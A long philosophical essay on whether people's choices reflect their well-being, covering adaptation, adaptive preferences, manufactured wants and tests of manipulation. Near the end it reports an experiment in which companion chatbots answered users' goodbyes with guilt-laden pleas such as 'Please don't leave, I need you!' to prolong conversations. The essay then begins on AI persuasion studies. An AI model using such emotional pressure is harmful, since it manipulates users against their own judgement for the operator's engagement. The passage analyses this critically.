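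The two answers agreed 83% of the time. In the other cases, about one in six, people expected to choose the option they thought would be worse for their well-being. Among Cornell students who saw a difference in happiness between the two jobs, 23% would choose the job with more money despite expecting to be happier in the one with more sleep, and only 1% did the reverse. Careless errors should have gone in both directions about equally often, so they are unlikely to explain this imbalance.

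The students' choices conflicted least often with their predictions of what would make them happier when little was at stake. Only 5% of their answers conflicted when the choice was between an apple and an orange, compared with 38% when it was between following a passion and a more practical career. Most students whose answers conflicted on the career question said they would take the practical career despite expecting it to make them less happy.

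The researchers also asked the students how each option would affect eleven other aspects of their lives. A sense of purpose, control over their lives, their family's happiness and social status helped explain what they would choose, even after allowing for expected happiness. But expected happiness was by far the best single predictor. It explained 38% of the variation in choices by itself, while the other eleven aspects together explained 21%, and all twelve explained 41%. Expected happiness predicted the students' choices fairly well overall, but was least accurate for the decisions they considered important.

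When asked about any such conflicts in their answers, only 7% of the students called them mistakes, though 23% thought they would regret them. Some respondents also said which option they would *want* themselves to choose, which is close to Frankfurt's idea of a second-order volition. In 28% of cases, this differed from the option they expected to choose. Using these answers in place of expected choices didn't change the main findings, so the conflict between choice and happiness isn't only due to weak self-control.

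These findings all concern hypothetical choices and predicted feelings. Asking the same people both questions may also have exaggerated the conflict, since the average gap was about two-thirds as large when separate groups answered them. The same researchers later studied a real decision, medical students' choice of hospital residency. In an interview about that work, Knowledge at Wharton reported that people often knowingly pass up the most pleasurable option for other things that matter to them.

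### Wanting and liking

Wanting something can also be separate from enjoying it in the brain. Neuroscientists once widely regarded dopamine as the brain's pleasure chemical. Kent Berridge, of the University of Michigan, tested this by watching the faces of rats, which stick out their tongues at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human babies do. He and his colleague Terry Robinson destroyed nearly all the dopamine in the parts of rats' brains that drive them to seek rewards. The rats stopped eating and would have starved without artificial feeding, but they still showed the normal signs of enjoying sugar when it was put in their mouths.

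Animals can also want a reward more without enjoying it more. Mice with unusually high dopamine levels went after sweet food more eagerly than normal mice, but didn't show more pleasure when they tasted it. To increase the signs of pleasure, researchers had to stimulate small "hotspots" elsewhere in the reward system, for instance with opioids.

A 2013 experiment suggests that wanting is more than the memory of past liking. Berridge and another colleague taught rats to associate the appearance of a lever with a squirt of disgustingly salty water, and the rats began to avoid the lever. The researchers then used drugs to make the rats' bodies crave salt. The next time the lever appeared, the rats rushed to it, although they had only ever found the salty water disgusting.

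Wanting in this sense is an urge that cues can trigger, and it may have little to do with what a person thinks is worth having. In Robinson and Berridge's account of addiction, repeated drug use can make the wanting system more sensitive, so cravings grow even if the drug gives less pleasure than it used to. Related evidence comes from people with Parkinson's disease, some of whom start gambling compulsively when they take drugs that mimic dopamine. A recent trial with AI companions looked for a similar split between wanting and liking.

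Much of the direct evidence that wanting and liking can differ comes from rodents' facial reactions, and people usually like what they want. Choosing a meal is therefore still decent evidence of enjoying it. The inference is weaker when someone keeps returning to something with strong cues and quick rewards, such as a slot machine. How often they return measures how strongly the machine attracts them, and researchers would have to ask them separately whether they enjoy playing.

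### What people get used to

Even when people enjoy what they choose, the enjoyment may fade. For a 1978 study, Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman interviewed 22 lottery winners, 29 people paralysed in accidents and 22 other people, who rated their current happiness from 0 to 5. The winners averaged 4.00, the comparison group 3.82 and the accident victims 2.96. People often misreport the study as showing that lottery winners and accident victims end up equally happy.

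The accident victims were less happy than both other groups, though perhaps happier than many readers would guess. The winners weren't significantly happier than the comparison group, but each of these two groups had only 22 people, so the study could easily have missed a real difference. The researchers also interviewed each person only once, so they couldn't observe anyone adapting. A much larger Swedish study by Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini (2020) found that big lottery wins raised life satisfaction for more than a decade, with smaller effects on happiness and mental health.

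Panel surveys, in which the same people are interviewed every year, are better evidence. The German Socio-Economic Panel has run since 1984, and Richard Lucas and his colleagues have used it to follow people's life satisfaction before and after major events.

- **Marriage.** Life satisfaction rises around the time of the wedding and, on average, returns to its earlier level within a few years. The average hides large differences between people, some of whom stay more satisfied.
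- **Unemployment.** Satisfaction drops sharply and recovers only partly. On average it stayed below its earlier level even after people found new jobs.
- **Disability.** Lucas (2007), using German and British data, found lasting drops of between 0.4 and 1.3 standard deviations, with little recovery. Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee (2008), who analysed the British data differently, estimated that people recovered 30% to 50% of the loss.

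People therefore adapt a good deal to some events and much less to others. These surveys can't fully separate a change in how people feel from a change in what they count as a seven out of ten. Amartya Sen's more basic objection is that people living in deprivation may report being satisfied because they have learned to expect little.

Adaptation can also make choices a poor guide to well-being. Kahneman and Sugden (2005) argue that people underestimate how much they will adapt and exaggerate the importance of whatever they are thinking about. If so, the respondents who would give up sleep for $60,000 a year could be wrong about how much happier the sleep would make them, and choosing the money might reduce their happiness by more or less than they expect.

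### The experience machine

Better measurement would correct these errors, but it would not show that only feelings matter. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick imagined an experience machine to test that claim. Its users float in a tank and choose their experiences from a large library, two years' worth at a time.

He gave three reasons for refusing. People want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. They want to be a certain sort of person, and someone floating in a tank is neither courageous nor kind. They also want contact with a reality deeper than anything people have made. If these are good reasons, two lives that feel exactly the same can differ in value.

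But people may refuse partly because they prefer the life they already have. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard (2010) tested this by reversing the story. He asked students to imagine learning that their lives had taken place inside a machine, and to choose whether to stay or leave for reality. When he told them only that their real life was very different, 46% chose to stay. The share was 50% when their real life was that of a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, and 87% when they were really in a maximum-security prison.

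If everyone valued reality above all else, hardly anyone would have stayed in the machine, so attachment to the familiar probably explains some of the refusals in Nozick's version. It doesn't explain all of them, because in the version that said little about real life, about half the students gave up everything they had known to live in the real world. Some of them may just have been curious. The students who chose the machine over prison could also have cared about reality, but not enough to accept prison.

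Dan Weijers (2014) tried to remove the bias by asking about a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, with most of his enjoyable experiences in the machine. A little over half of the respondents said the machine would be best for the stranger, whereas philosophers often assume that nearly everyone would reject it. A large minority still thought the less enjoyable life would be better for him.

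People's own situations also affect simpler comparisons. Adler, Dolan and colleagues (2021), in *Better the devil you know*, asked 4,000 people in Britain and the United States to choose between lives that were happier and lives that were physically healthier. Happier people more often chose the happier lives, and healthier people more often chose the healthier ones. They might have favoured what they were used to or understood its value better.

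### Satisfaction that is informed and autonomous

In *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996), L. W. Sumner tries to keep well-being subjective without accepting that a deceived person's contentment is enough for it. He defines happiness as satisfaction with one's life, which includes both feeling and judging that it is going well. A person is well off when her happiness is *authentic*, which requires it to be informed and autonomous.

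For Sumner, information a person lacks matters only if it would change how satisfied she is with her life. He discusses a woman who has been happy for years with a partner who, unknown to her, is unfaithful and is using her. If she would see her life differently on finding out, her present satisfaction doesn't settle how well her life is going. But she might learn the truth and still be glad of those years, and Sumner thinks this is for her to decide. His view therefore allows that someone who plugged into the experience machine with full knowledge, and would remain satisfied if reminded of it, could be living well.

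The autonomy condition concerns where her standards came from. Sumner discounts satisfaction that results from indoctrination, brainwashing or social conditioning that teaches people to accept a lesser role. He can therefore discount the contentment of the citizens in *Brave New World*, even though it is sincere.

Critics can fairly ask why, if well-being depends on a person's own point of view, it should matter how she came to have it. Sumner's reply is that satisfaction counts because it expresses her own assessment of her life, and an assessment that someone else has implanted isn't really hers. This reply requires a way to distinguish implanting from ordinary upbringing or honest persuasion. The year-long campaign to make Ruth care about certificates contained no falsehoods, and it isn't obvious whether it counts as implanting.

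Life satisfaction surveys do not test for either condition. Sumner's practical advice is to accept people's reports unless there is a particular reason to doubt them. There is such a reason for the Ruth who wants to speak Spanish, because she is content only while she believes that she is learning it. A ten-minute conversation in Spanish would test that belief and show whether she remains satisfied.

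## How people come to want less when options are closed

If Ruth wrongly thinks she is learning Spanish, a short conversation in the language would correct her. But suppose she gave up after a teacher told her that she could never be fluent. She now knows she can't speak Spanish and says she doesn't mind, so the conversation wouldn't help her.

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. *Sour grapes* (Elster, 1982) uses the fable as a model for adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting what they want to what they can get. The fox's indifference is a poor reason for withholding the grapes, because he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them. Yet someone who judges policies only by how well they satisfy people's wants would see no harm in withholding them. Richard Holton, in a preface to Elster's book *Sour Grapes* (1983), adds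 that if people's wants adapted without limit, every policy would satisfy them. Satisfaction would then give no guidance about which policy to choose.

### How the want fades

Wanting things you can't have is hard to live with. On Elster's account, the discomfort sets off a process that relieves it by lowering the want. The person doesn't intend this, and Elster compares it to a drive. The process usually makes what is out of reach seem worse rather than making what is available seem better. A man in a disappointing marriage, for example, might dwell on the faults of the women who rejected him instead of his wife's good points. The process also tends to lower people's wants further than their circumstances require.

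Elster distinguishes adaptive preference formation from several other processes that also make people's wants and options match, or that make disappointment easier to bear.

| Process | Example | How it differs |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | A farm worker moves to the city and discovers that he likes it | Moving back to the farm doesn't by itself restore his old preference |
| Character planning | An employee who missed a promotion deliberately learns to enjoy the free time | He intends the change |
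| Precommitment | A couple marry partly to stop themselves separating on a whim | The preference comes first, and they restrict their options to suit it |
| Wishful thinking | The employee tells himself that his bosses fear his ability | He misjudges the situation, not the value of the job |
| Manipulation | Someone deliberately gets others to want little | Another person causes the change |

If the employee instead decides that the top job wasn't worth having, and would have thought otherwise if he had got it, his preference is adaptive. Holton notes that the fable is a slightly awkward example because the fox makes a factual mistake about the grapes. In a purer case, the fox would know they were sweet but stop wanting them. Hedonic adaptation, the fading of feelings after an event, is different because someone may stop being upset about an injury and still want very much to walk.

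One of these processes can turn into another. A couple who married in order to stay together may later want to stay only because leaving has become so hard. Elster notes that some people avoid marriage so they can be sure their love isn't adaptive. He also thinks that subjects become content with little because they would find constant frustration intolerable, not because their low expectations benefit their rulers, though they do.

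### What happens when the option reopens

We can't tell which process produced a person's wants from the wants alone, so Elster looks at what happens when the person's options change. Suppose the farm worker preferred the country while he lived there and prefers the city now. If he learned something by moving, he should still prefer the city after going back to the farm, but if he merely got used to each place, his preference should switch back. Elster offers this as a guide rather than a definition, because addiction can also change preferences irreversibly, and someone who has learned something may later change his mind after learning more.

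When a closed option opens, people may readapt to the new range of options, or they may stop adapting. If they start wanting things they still can't have, that is a sign that they have stopped. Elster sees a possible example in *The American Soldier*, a study which found that soldiers were *more* frustrated about promotion in the services where their chances were better. The sociologist Robert Merton thought that frequent promotions had raised excessive hopes. Elster suggests that soldiers with little chance of promotion may have stopped wanting it, and that those with a real chance had begun to want it again.

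He also proposes a test that doesn't require waiting for circumstances to change. If a woman wants to do something, is free to do it, and knows that she is equally free not to, then a lack of alternatives can't have shaped her want, though some other disreputable cause might have. A weaker sign is that she wants many other things she can't have, which suggests that she doesn't generally limit her wants to her options.

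A further condition is meant to separate adaptive preferences from those that someone has deliberately cultivated. Let $P_1$ mean "is preferred to" when one set of options is available, and $P_2$ the same for another set. Elster tentatively proposes that, if a person's preferences are autonomous, there should be no two things $x$ and $y$ for which

$$x\,P_1\,y \quad \text{and} \quad y\,P_2\,x$$

Someone who loses an option can reasonably become indifferent where he used to have a preference, since he doesn't need to make fine distinctions among things he can't have. But a fox that gives up on the grapes has no reason to start preferring strawberries to raspberries if he used to prefer raspberries. In another of Elster's examples, a free man would rather be a prisoner in a concentration camp than a guard, but once inside the camp, he would rather be a guard than a prisoner, or even than be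 free. Bovens (1992) makes a similar distinction in *Sour grapes and character planning*. He argues that character planning, unlike sour grapes, leaves a person with coherent preferences.

To apply the reopening test to the Ruth who gave up, suppose a second teacher hears her speak, tells her that fluency is realistic, and offers her conversation practice. If Ruth signs up at once, she was content with the certificate largely because she thought she couldn't have more. If she declines, she may have found out that she dislikes languages, she may have settled into wanting less, or she may not believe the teacher.

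### Happier before

Reopening options can make people less satisfied. Elster's main example is the Industrial Revolution, which may have raised people's wants faster than their ability to satisfy them. As an invented example, suppose people rated their lives at 7 out of 10 before industrialisation and at 6 afterwards, when they had higher incomes but also wanted more. By their new standards, they would rate the old life at 3.

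Nobody in the new society would choose to go back, yet satisfaction has fallen from 7 per person to 6. A utilitarian who adds up satisfaction would have to prefer the old society. One who only has rankings can't decide, because people in each society rank their own way of life first. Elster finds it unacceptable to prefer the old society, but also sees no use in a method that can't decide. He thinks people gain autonomy when they stop adapting, and that this must sometimes matter more than a loss of satisfaction. He doesn't think wanting ever more goods is a good way to live, and accepts that it eventually becomes something like an addiction, but he denies that the early industrial workers had reached that point.

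Elster acknowledges gaps in this argument. Some of the frustration may have come from unrealistic hopes, which a utilitarian could dismiss as irrational, and he sees no simple way to separate it from frustration due to higher aspirations. He also admits that he can't define an autonomous want. He can list many processes that make wants less autonomous, but he isn't confident that a want is autonomous just because none of them shaped it.

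### People who never had the option

Elster's process removes a want that a person already had, as when the fox wanted the grapes and then decided against them. Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who developed the capability approach, are more concerned with people who have learned to hope for little because they have been deprived all their lives. Such people may never have had such a want. Terlazzo (2014), in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*, recounts Nussbaum's conversations with women in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh who had no electricity, teachers or bus services. They did not think this was bad, because they had never known anything else.

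Elster's test is harder to interpret here. If a bus service starts and the women come to value it, they may have been released from an adaptation or learned for the first time what a bus service is like. By his distinctions, the second would be ordinary learning. In either case, it would have been a mistake to treat their earlier contentment as a reason not to run buses.

Sen's best-known evidence comes from a health survey that the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health carried out at Singur, near Calcutta, in 1944, just after the Great Bengal Famine. In Sen's figures, as reported in *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (Begon, 2015), 48.5% of widowers described their health as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with only 2.5% of widows, although malnutrition and related health problems were more common among the widows. Sen attributes this to women's subordinate position, especially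 within the family, which had accustomed them to less food and worse health.

A health service that relied on these answers would have put the widowers first and identified at most one widow in forty as needing care. Because malnutrition was widespread among the widows, their own reports would have been nearly useless for finding the sick.

The two percentages are weaker evidence about why the widows answered as they did. Poor health may have come to seem normal to them, or they may have thought that complaining was wrong or pointless, or kept the word "ill" for something more serious. Any of these would make their answers a bad guide to what they needed, but only the first would mean they had come to expect less. The survey compared two groups at one time, so it couldn't show whether anyone's standards had fallen. The percentages also don't show how many people answered, whether the widowers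 were older, or who else was in the room. A widow who called her health good might still have wanted more to eat, since a health rating is not a preference.

### Three accounts of what has gone wrong

For Elster, an adaptive preference is faulty because of how it arose. A process that the person neither chose nor noticed has shaped what she wants, so the want isn't fully her own. A preference can be adaptive or autonomous whether the thing she wants is good or bad.

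Nussbaum thinks this approach condemns too much. A child gives up the wish to fly like a bird and avoids a lifetime of frustration, and adults come to terms with never being the best opera singer in the world. These changes may happen without people noticing, and they are no cause for worry. She argues that we need an account of which goods people are entitled to if we are to separate these cases from those of the women in Andhra Pradesh. In Terlazzo's reconstruction of Nussbaum's early view, a preference is adaptive if it fails to reflect the value of something on Nussbaum's list of central capabilities. Nussbaum's other examples suggest a narrower version, in which unjust deprivation must also have caused this failure.

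Begon describes how Nussbaum applies this to educational videos that an Indian organisation of self-employed women made to show other women their options. Nussbaum regards the resulting change in preferences as progress because the videos encouraged self-respect and economic independence. If the videos had taught women to hide indoors all day, she would not call the result a correction, however carefully the women had thought about it. Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, accepts that this goes against some of women's preferences about their own lives. She limits the paternalism by making the political goal the *capability*, so that a woman who has the opportunity can still turn it down.

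Serene Khader's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) keeps the idea of a conflict with basic human goods but drops the suggestion that anything is wrong with the person. Khader calls a preference *inappropriately adaptive* if it is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, arose in conditions that work against flourishing, and could be expected to change in better ones. According to the review of her book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she argues that none of the several theories of autonomy she considers explains the problem acceptably, because some are implausible or of little use in development work and others would recommend objectionable ways of changing people's minds. She proposes instead that outsiders deliberate with the people affected about what prevents them from living a life they would consider good.

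This fits the Bengal widows better than the image of a self-deceiving fox. As Begon explains, Khader points out that a widow whose circumstances are unlikely to change may be responding rationally to them. If she gives her food to her children, she may do so because she cares more about them than about herself, or because she will need healthy children to look after her later, so she can be malnourished even though her agency is intact.

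### Adapting for good reasons

Donald Bruckner defends adaptive preferences against the charge that they are generally irrational. As Breakey explains in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, Bruckner asks whether a person could autonomously keep a preference, regardless of how she got it. In his view, the preference is rational if she would endorse it after examining it.

Breakey supports this with the case of Amy, whose parents forced her to practise tennis relentlessly as a child because they hoped to make money from her talent. Amy, now an adult and free of her parents, loves the game. Forbidding her to play would harm her, even though her preference has a shameful origin. Breakey also thinks that giving up hopeless desires is often wise, because it spares people disappointment, anxiety about things they can't control, and years of effort they could put into something else.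 He calls this *Hellenistic adaptation*, after the Stoics and Epicureans, and argues that it needn't be fully deliberate to count as autonomous. Someone who burns old photographs of a former lover and tells himself to get on with life is shaping his desires, though with much less discipline than a Stoic.

This is a convincing reply to anyone who would dismiss a preference just because circumstances produced it. It works less well where deprivation has also limited what the person can draw on when examining the preference. A woman who has never met anyone with clean water at home might reflect on fetching water from a dirty well and find nothing wrong with it. Bruckner could require her to know more about the alternatives, but the more information he requires, the closer his view comes to the ideal-adviser view and its difficulties. Breakey himself recommends some caution about using adaptive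 preferences in politics, even where we should respect them as the person's own.

### Making the best of a bad situation

Baber (2017), in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, doubts that the usual examples involve adapted preferences at all. One of Nussbaum's subjects, Jayamma, hauled bricks at a kiln for less money than men earned for lighter work. She didn't protest, and Nussbaum writes that she didn't waste energy getting upset about what she couldn't change. Baber thinks this was sensible. Jayamma could see how things went for other women like her. She would gladly have taken a better job, but none was available, and getting angry would only have made her life worse.

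Another woman, Vasanti, stayed for years with a husband who beat her because she believed she would be homeless if she left. Her preferences, in order, were a home without beatings, a home with occasional beatings, and no home. When she learned that her own family would take her back, she left. On Baber's reading, Vasanti never preferred abuse and stayed because she had false but reasonable beliefs about her options.

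*Adaptive Preference Tradeoffs* describes a mother who can't feed her ten-year-old daughter and marries her to a man with a stable income. The mother knows that child marriage is harmful and doesn't think it good that her daughter is marrying, but she believes her daughter won't survive otherwise. Her choice doesn't show that she approves of child marriage.

Baber and Elster would interpret the reopening test in almost opposite ways. If the fox jumps for the grapes once they are within reach, Elster would say that its desire had faded and returned. Baber defines a preference as a disposition to choose something given adequate information, so she would say the fox preferred the grapes all along and had merely stopped yearning for them. Breakey's explanation lies between these two: he thinks such quick reversals happen when people cover a desire with scorn and a habit of dwelling on the object's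 defects, which they can easily drop if the object becomes available.

Baber takes failing to jump at a better option as the sign that someone's preferences have really changed. Her example is a 1973 bank robbery in Stockholm, in which hostages became attached to the robbers, refused help from the authorities, and defended their captors afterwards. One hostage said that her values had changed. Baber thinks such changes are rare, and that nothing similar happened in Andhra Pradesh, where malnourished women without reliable clean water began demanding it after a government consciousness-raising programme. In her view, the women had always preferred clean water and had learned that protesting might work.

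Baber is probably right about Vasanti, whose behaviour changed as soon as her options did. The Andhra Pradesh women are a less clear case. Baber criticises Nussbaum for speculating about what Jayamma thought her rights were, but she is also guessing when she describes what these women would have said before the programme. The programme gave them information and encouraged new attitudes at the same time, so their later protests fit both Baber's account and Nussbaum's.

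Surveys on domestic violence are similarly ambiguous. In Nigeria, the share of women who said it was all right for a husband to beat his wife fell from 44% in 2003 to 21% in 2013. Baber suggests that many women who say this are reporting the local rules, not their own values, and that education and wealth help them distinguish the two. But the fall would look the same if women had sincerely accepted the rule and later rejected it.

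Baber's defence of preference theories also concedes much of what critics of those theories wanted. If Jayamma's real preferences are the ones she would act on with better options and adequate information, an observer can't infer them from her present choices or her lack of complaint. Baber and Nussbaum would both try to get her a better job and refuse to treat her silence as consent to the one she has.

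### Whether adaptation matters

Dale Dorsey goes further and calls adaptive preferences a red herring. According to *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (Eftekhari 2021), Dorsey argues that if such preferences are a problem, something other than the adaptation must explain why. For example, two women might not want an education, one because she grew up where there was no school for girls and the other because her rich family despised learning. If missing an education is bad for both, it seems bad for the same reason, even though only the first woman adapted to a closed option. The child who stops wanting to fly also supports Dorsey's view, because the child's adaptation isn't a problem.

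Eftekhari responds that adaptive preferences can be irrational, and looks to their psychology to explain why. That might support part of Elster's account, but it would not apply to Khader's widows, who may have been rational.

A better reply is that adaptation matters as evidence, even if it isn't what makes a preference bad. If Ruth would have said she was content whatever the class had offered, we can learn very little about the class from her contentment. Similarly, if most widows would have called their health good whether or not they had enough to eat, we couldn't learn from their answers whether they did. Even if Dorsey is right that adaptation never makes a life worse, an outsider would still need to know whether it had happened before relying on what someone reported.

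### Whose testimony counts

Elizabeth Barnes has argued that it is also dangerous to treat disabled people's contentment as suspect. As Begon presents her argument, the capability approach counts a physical disability as the absence of some basic good, such as bodily health. Anyone who prefers her life as a disabled person therefore seems to prefer something worse, and on Nussbaum's view her preference is adaptive. Theorists can then dismiss what she says about her own life, although she knows far more about it than they do.

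Nussbaum's argument also risks being circular. She hopes that people from many cultures can agree on which capabilities are central. But if only people with reliable preferences take part, and people must value the central capabilities for their preferences to count as reliable, then those who disagree are excluded. In Terlazzo's view, this disrespects them. Nussbaum leaves people free to live by their own convictions, because she wants governments to provide opportunities without forcing anyone to use them. But Terlazzo thinks she doesn't recognise those convictions as valuable when they conflict with her list of central capabilities.

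Begon replies that the phrase "adaptive preference" conflates two claims, that a preference is a poor guide to what is good for the person and that it is a poor guide to what she is owed. A widow who gives her food to her children may be right about what is best for her, given what she cares about and what she can get, but it doesn't follow that a hospital should treat her after a better-fed man who complains more. Likewise, someone can be right that her life with a disability is going well and still have a claim to a ramp, a job or medical care that others take for granted, and offering her these doesn't require calling her irrational.

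This does more to answer the insult than to settle the disagreement over which capabilities belong on the list. Begon contrasts a celibate monk, who values sexual opportunities but gives them up, with an asexual person, who thinks they are unimportant to a good life. The asexual person's view is evidence against including those opportunities on the list, while the monk's choice is not. Someone drawing up a list needs a reason to discount that evidence, and it isn't a reason merely that the person lacks the capability.

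### What to ask someone who says she is content

If a person says she is content and isn't afraid to complain, that suggests she isn't in distress, and it is a reason not to take away what she has. Closing the kiln would not have helped Jayamma, and persuading Vasanti to leave before she had anywhere to go might have left her begging in the street. But neither woman's acceptance of her situation showed that she would refuse something better or that she was entitled to nothing more.

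To find that out, the outsider has to ask what options the woman believes she has. Vasanti might have been able to explain that she was staying for the roof over her head. A useful question is whether she would stay if she had another home, because it removes the loss she fears from the alternative. If she says she would leave, she hasn't adapted in Elster's sense, and she needs a home more than a discussion of her values.

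If she says she would stay anyway, her history matters. She may once have wanted something else and stopped when it seemed hopeless, or she may have tried it and disliked it. She may never have met anyone who lives differently. She may also have a reason the outsider hasn't thought of, which is Barnes's point. The outsider should also find out whether she can answer safely, because her answer to a question about her husband means little if he is listening.

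Even honest answers to hypothetical questions can be wrong, especially about an unfamiliar life. Elster suggests letting people try alternatives without committing themselves, though he warns that someone who was always trying out different lives would have less character of her own. Ruth could take a month of conversation practice and keep her place in the certificate class. If she spends the month talking happily with her neighbours and then decides the certificate is all she wants, there is little reason left to blame the first teacher for her choice. If she drops out after two lessons because she is sure she will fail, the first teacher may still be the reason.

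## How wants are manufactured and manipulated

The teacher who told Ruth that she would never be fluent had nothing to gain from her giving up. An adaptive preference forms when an option is closed to someone, whatever anyone intended. Other wants exist because somebody profits from them.

### Galbraith's demons

Economists usually count it as a benefit when production satisfies people's wants. In *The Affluent Society*, the economist John Kenneth Galbraith (1958) objected that "one cannot defend production as satisfying wants if that production creates the wants." He called this creation of wants the *dependence effect*. It works partly through emulation, as people come to want what they see their neighbours own, and partly through advertising.

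Galbraith imagined a man attacked every morning by demons that gave him a passion sometimes for silk shirts and sometimes for kitchenware or orange squash. We would have every reason to find him the goods. But if he had cultivated the demons himself, and his efforts to satisfy them only stirred them up further, he might wonder whether he needed more goods or fewer demons.

According to Econlib's *John Kenneth Galbraith*, Galbraith accepted that there could be a good case for satisfying wants with frivolous or even immoral origins. He objected to cases where the same process creates a want and then satisfies it. A drinks company might persuade a thousand people to crave orange squash and then sell them some. If the only good the squash does is to end the craving, they are back where they started, but with less money. Parfit's addict is in much the same position each morning. The customers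 have gained something if they also enjoy the squash, but sales figures don't show whether they do.

Friedrich Hayek (1961), in *The ‘Non Sequitur’ of the ‘Dependence Effect’*, replied that this argument would discredit almost everything people care about. We are probably born wanting only food, shelter and sex, and we learn our other wants by seeing what other people enjoy. Nobody would want to read novels, for example, if nobody wrote them. Hayek also denied that any single producer can determine what people want, because each one competes with many others and is only a small influence on people's tastes.

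Hayek is right that a want can be important even though somebody taught it to us. But Galbraith's point still holds in a narrower form. When a seller has created a want, the fact that people then buy the product is weak evidence that they are better off. A woman who learned to love novels at school can offer other evidence, such as her enjoyment of them or how sorry she would be never to have started. To judge a want, we therefore need to know both how other people produced it and what else can be said for it. Hayek's claim that any one producer has limited power is an empirical one, and it may be truer of some influences than others.

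### Three tests of manipulation

Manipulation is, roughly, influence that changes what someone wants or does by getting round their judgement rather than informing it. Philosophers disagree about the exact test. A common proposal is that manipulation *bypasses reason*, influencing people without engaging their ability to deliberate. Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulators try to give people *faulty beliefs, desires or emotions*, meaning ones the manipulator himself thinks are inappropriate for them, such as fear of a danger he knows to be imaginary. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) emphasises *hidden influence*, and defines online manipulation as the use of information technology to covertly influence people's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide.

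The following four cases involve different kinds of influence. A Spanish teacher reads her class a poem she loves and explains what she sees in it, and some of the students start reading poetry. An advertiser shows friends laughing on a beach with bottles of orange squash, but says nothing about the squash. An online course renews every month unless the student unticks a box. A companion app, a chatbot that people talk to as a friend or partner, answers a user's goodbye with "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!"

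| Case | Does it bypass reason? | Does it induce a faulty belief or emotion? | Is it hidden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Partly, because her enthusiasm is catching | No, if she means what she says | No |
| Advertiser | Yes, it works by association | Yes, if viewers come to expect friendship from squash | Partly; viewers may not notice the effect on them |
| Default setting | Mostly, because it relies on inertia | Not usually | Often |
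| Companion app | Partly; it gives a reason to stay, but a bad one | Yes, if the guilt is unwarranted | The plea is open, but its purpose may not be |

The bypassing test is too broad. Warmth and a pleasant voice influence people without giving them reasons, and a teacher who avoided both would teach worse and be no more honest. The hidden-influence test does not easily cover the companion app, because guilt can work on people who see exactly what is happening. A defender of the test could answer that the user sees the plea but not the company's interest in keeping her online.

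Noggle's test explains most convincingly why the plea is manipulative, because the plea is meant to make the user feel guilty about hurting someone when, as far as the company knows, there is nobody to hurt. The test is of little help with the default, which could keep a student paying for a year without giving her any false beliefs. It also depends on what the influencer thinks, so if a language model produced the plea and nobody at the company wrote it, it may be unclear whose view of whether the guilt is warranted should count.

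The plea is a real example from an experiment. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first had a language model pose as a user and say goodbye 200 times to each of six companion apps. In five of the apps, an average of 37% of the replies used guilt, curiosity or some other emotional pressure to delay the user. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did this.

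The researchers then had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and say goodbye. People sent an average of 0.23 further messages after a neutral reply, 0.93 after the plea above, and 3.60 after "before you go, I want to say one more thing". Curiosity and anger helped explain the increase, but enjoyment didn't. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations in which people had answered a manipulative message. About three-quarters of these people had repeated that they were leaving, and many were just being polite. These were short, paid conversations with an unfamiliar chatbot, so they don't show how the same tactics affect someone attached to a companion.

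### Would she mind how it happened?

The year-long campaign to make Ruth care about certificates instead of Spanish might pass all three tests. The campaigner told her nothing false, gave her reasons, and could have been open about what he was doing.

*Historical* tests of autonomy examine how a person came to have a want. The philosopher John Christman proposed in 1991 that a want is autonomous if the person did not resist its development, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention to it. She must also be able to reflect on that process reasonably well, without self-deception or interference with her thinking. In later work he asks whether she would feel alienated from the want if she considered its history.

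A student who learns that her teacher's enthusiasm made her a reader will probably be grateful. A subscriber who learns that the company ticked the box because it expected her to forget will probably be annoyed and cancel. Someone who learns why she likes a brand of squash may not care. The companion app's user might feel tricked, or she might say she had guessed and likes being asked to stay. It seems right that people can answer differently, since the test is meant to establish whether a want is the person's own.

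But suppose this user has also learned from months with the app that anyone who loves you will beg you not to go. When she learns exactly how her wish to stay arose, she approves, because she judges it by a standard she got from the app. Christman's conditions exclude people whose ability to reflect has been impaired, but hers may be intact, since she reasons well from values that the app changed.

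Alfred Mele argues in *Autonomous Agents* (1995) that a person can fully endorse her values and still not be autonomous in holding them. He imagines two equally gifted philosophers. Ann works extremely hard because she has gradually come to value her work above almost everything else. Beth has other interests until their dean arranges for brainwashers to implant Ann's values in Beth overnight. The next day Beth is as devoted as Ann and, on reflection, fully endorses her new values. Mele holds that Ann is autonomous in this respect and Beth is not, because the brainwashers bypassed Beth's capacity to control her own mental life and left her with values she can't give up.

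That verdict on Beth is plainly right, but it is still hard to say what counts as bypassing someone's capacities. The test is also hard to apply to upbringing, because small children have hardly any such capacities to bypass. Ruth's year falls somewhere between teaching and brainwashing. She could have argued back at any point, and at each step she found the next one reasonable.

It helps to know what a person would have said beforehand. If Ruth, on her first evening in the class, would have refused to let anyone spend a year talking her out of Spanish, her later approval may itself be a product of that persuasion, which is a reason not to rely on it alone. This isn't conclusive, because people also resist good arguments, and some are later glad that a friend persisted.

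### How far AI can move opinions

These worries matter more in practice if AI systems can easily change people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. They were not told whether the persuader was a person or a machine.

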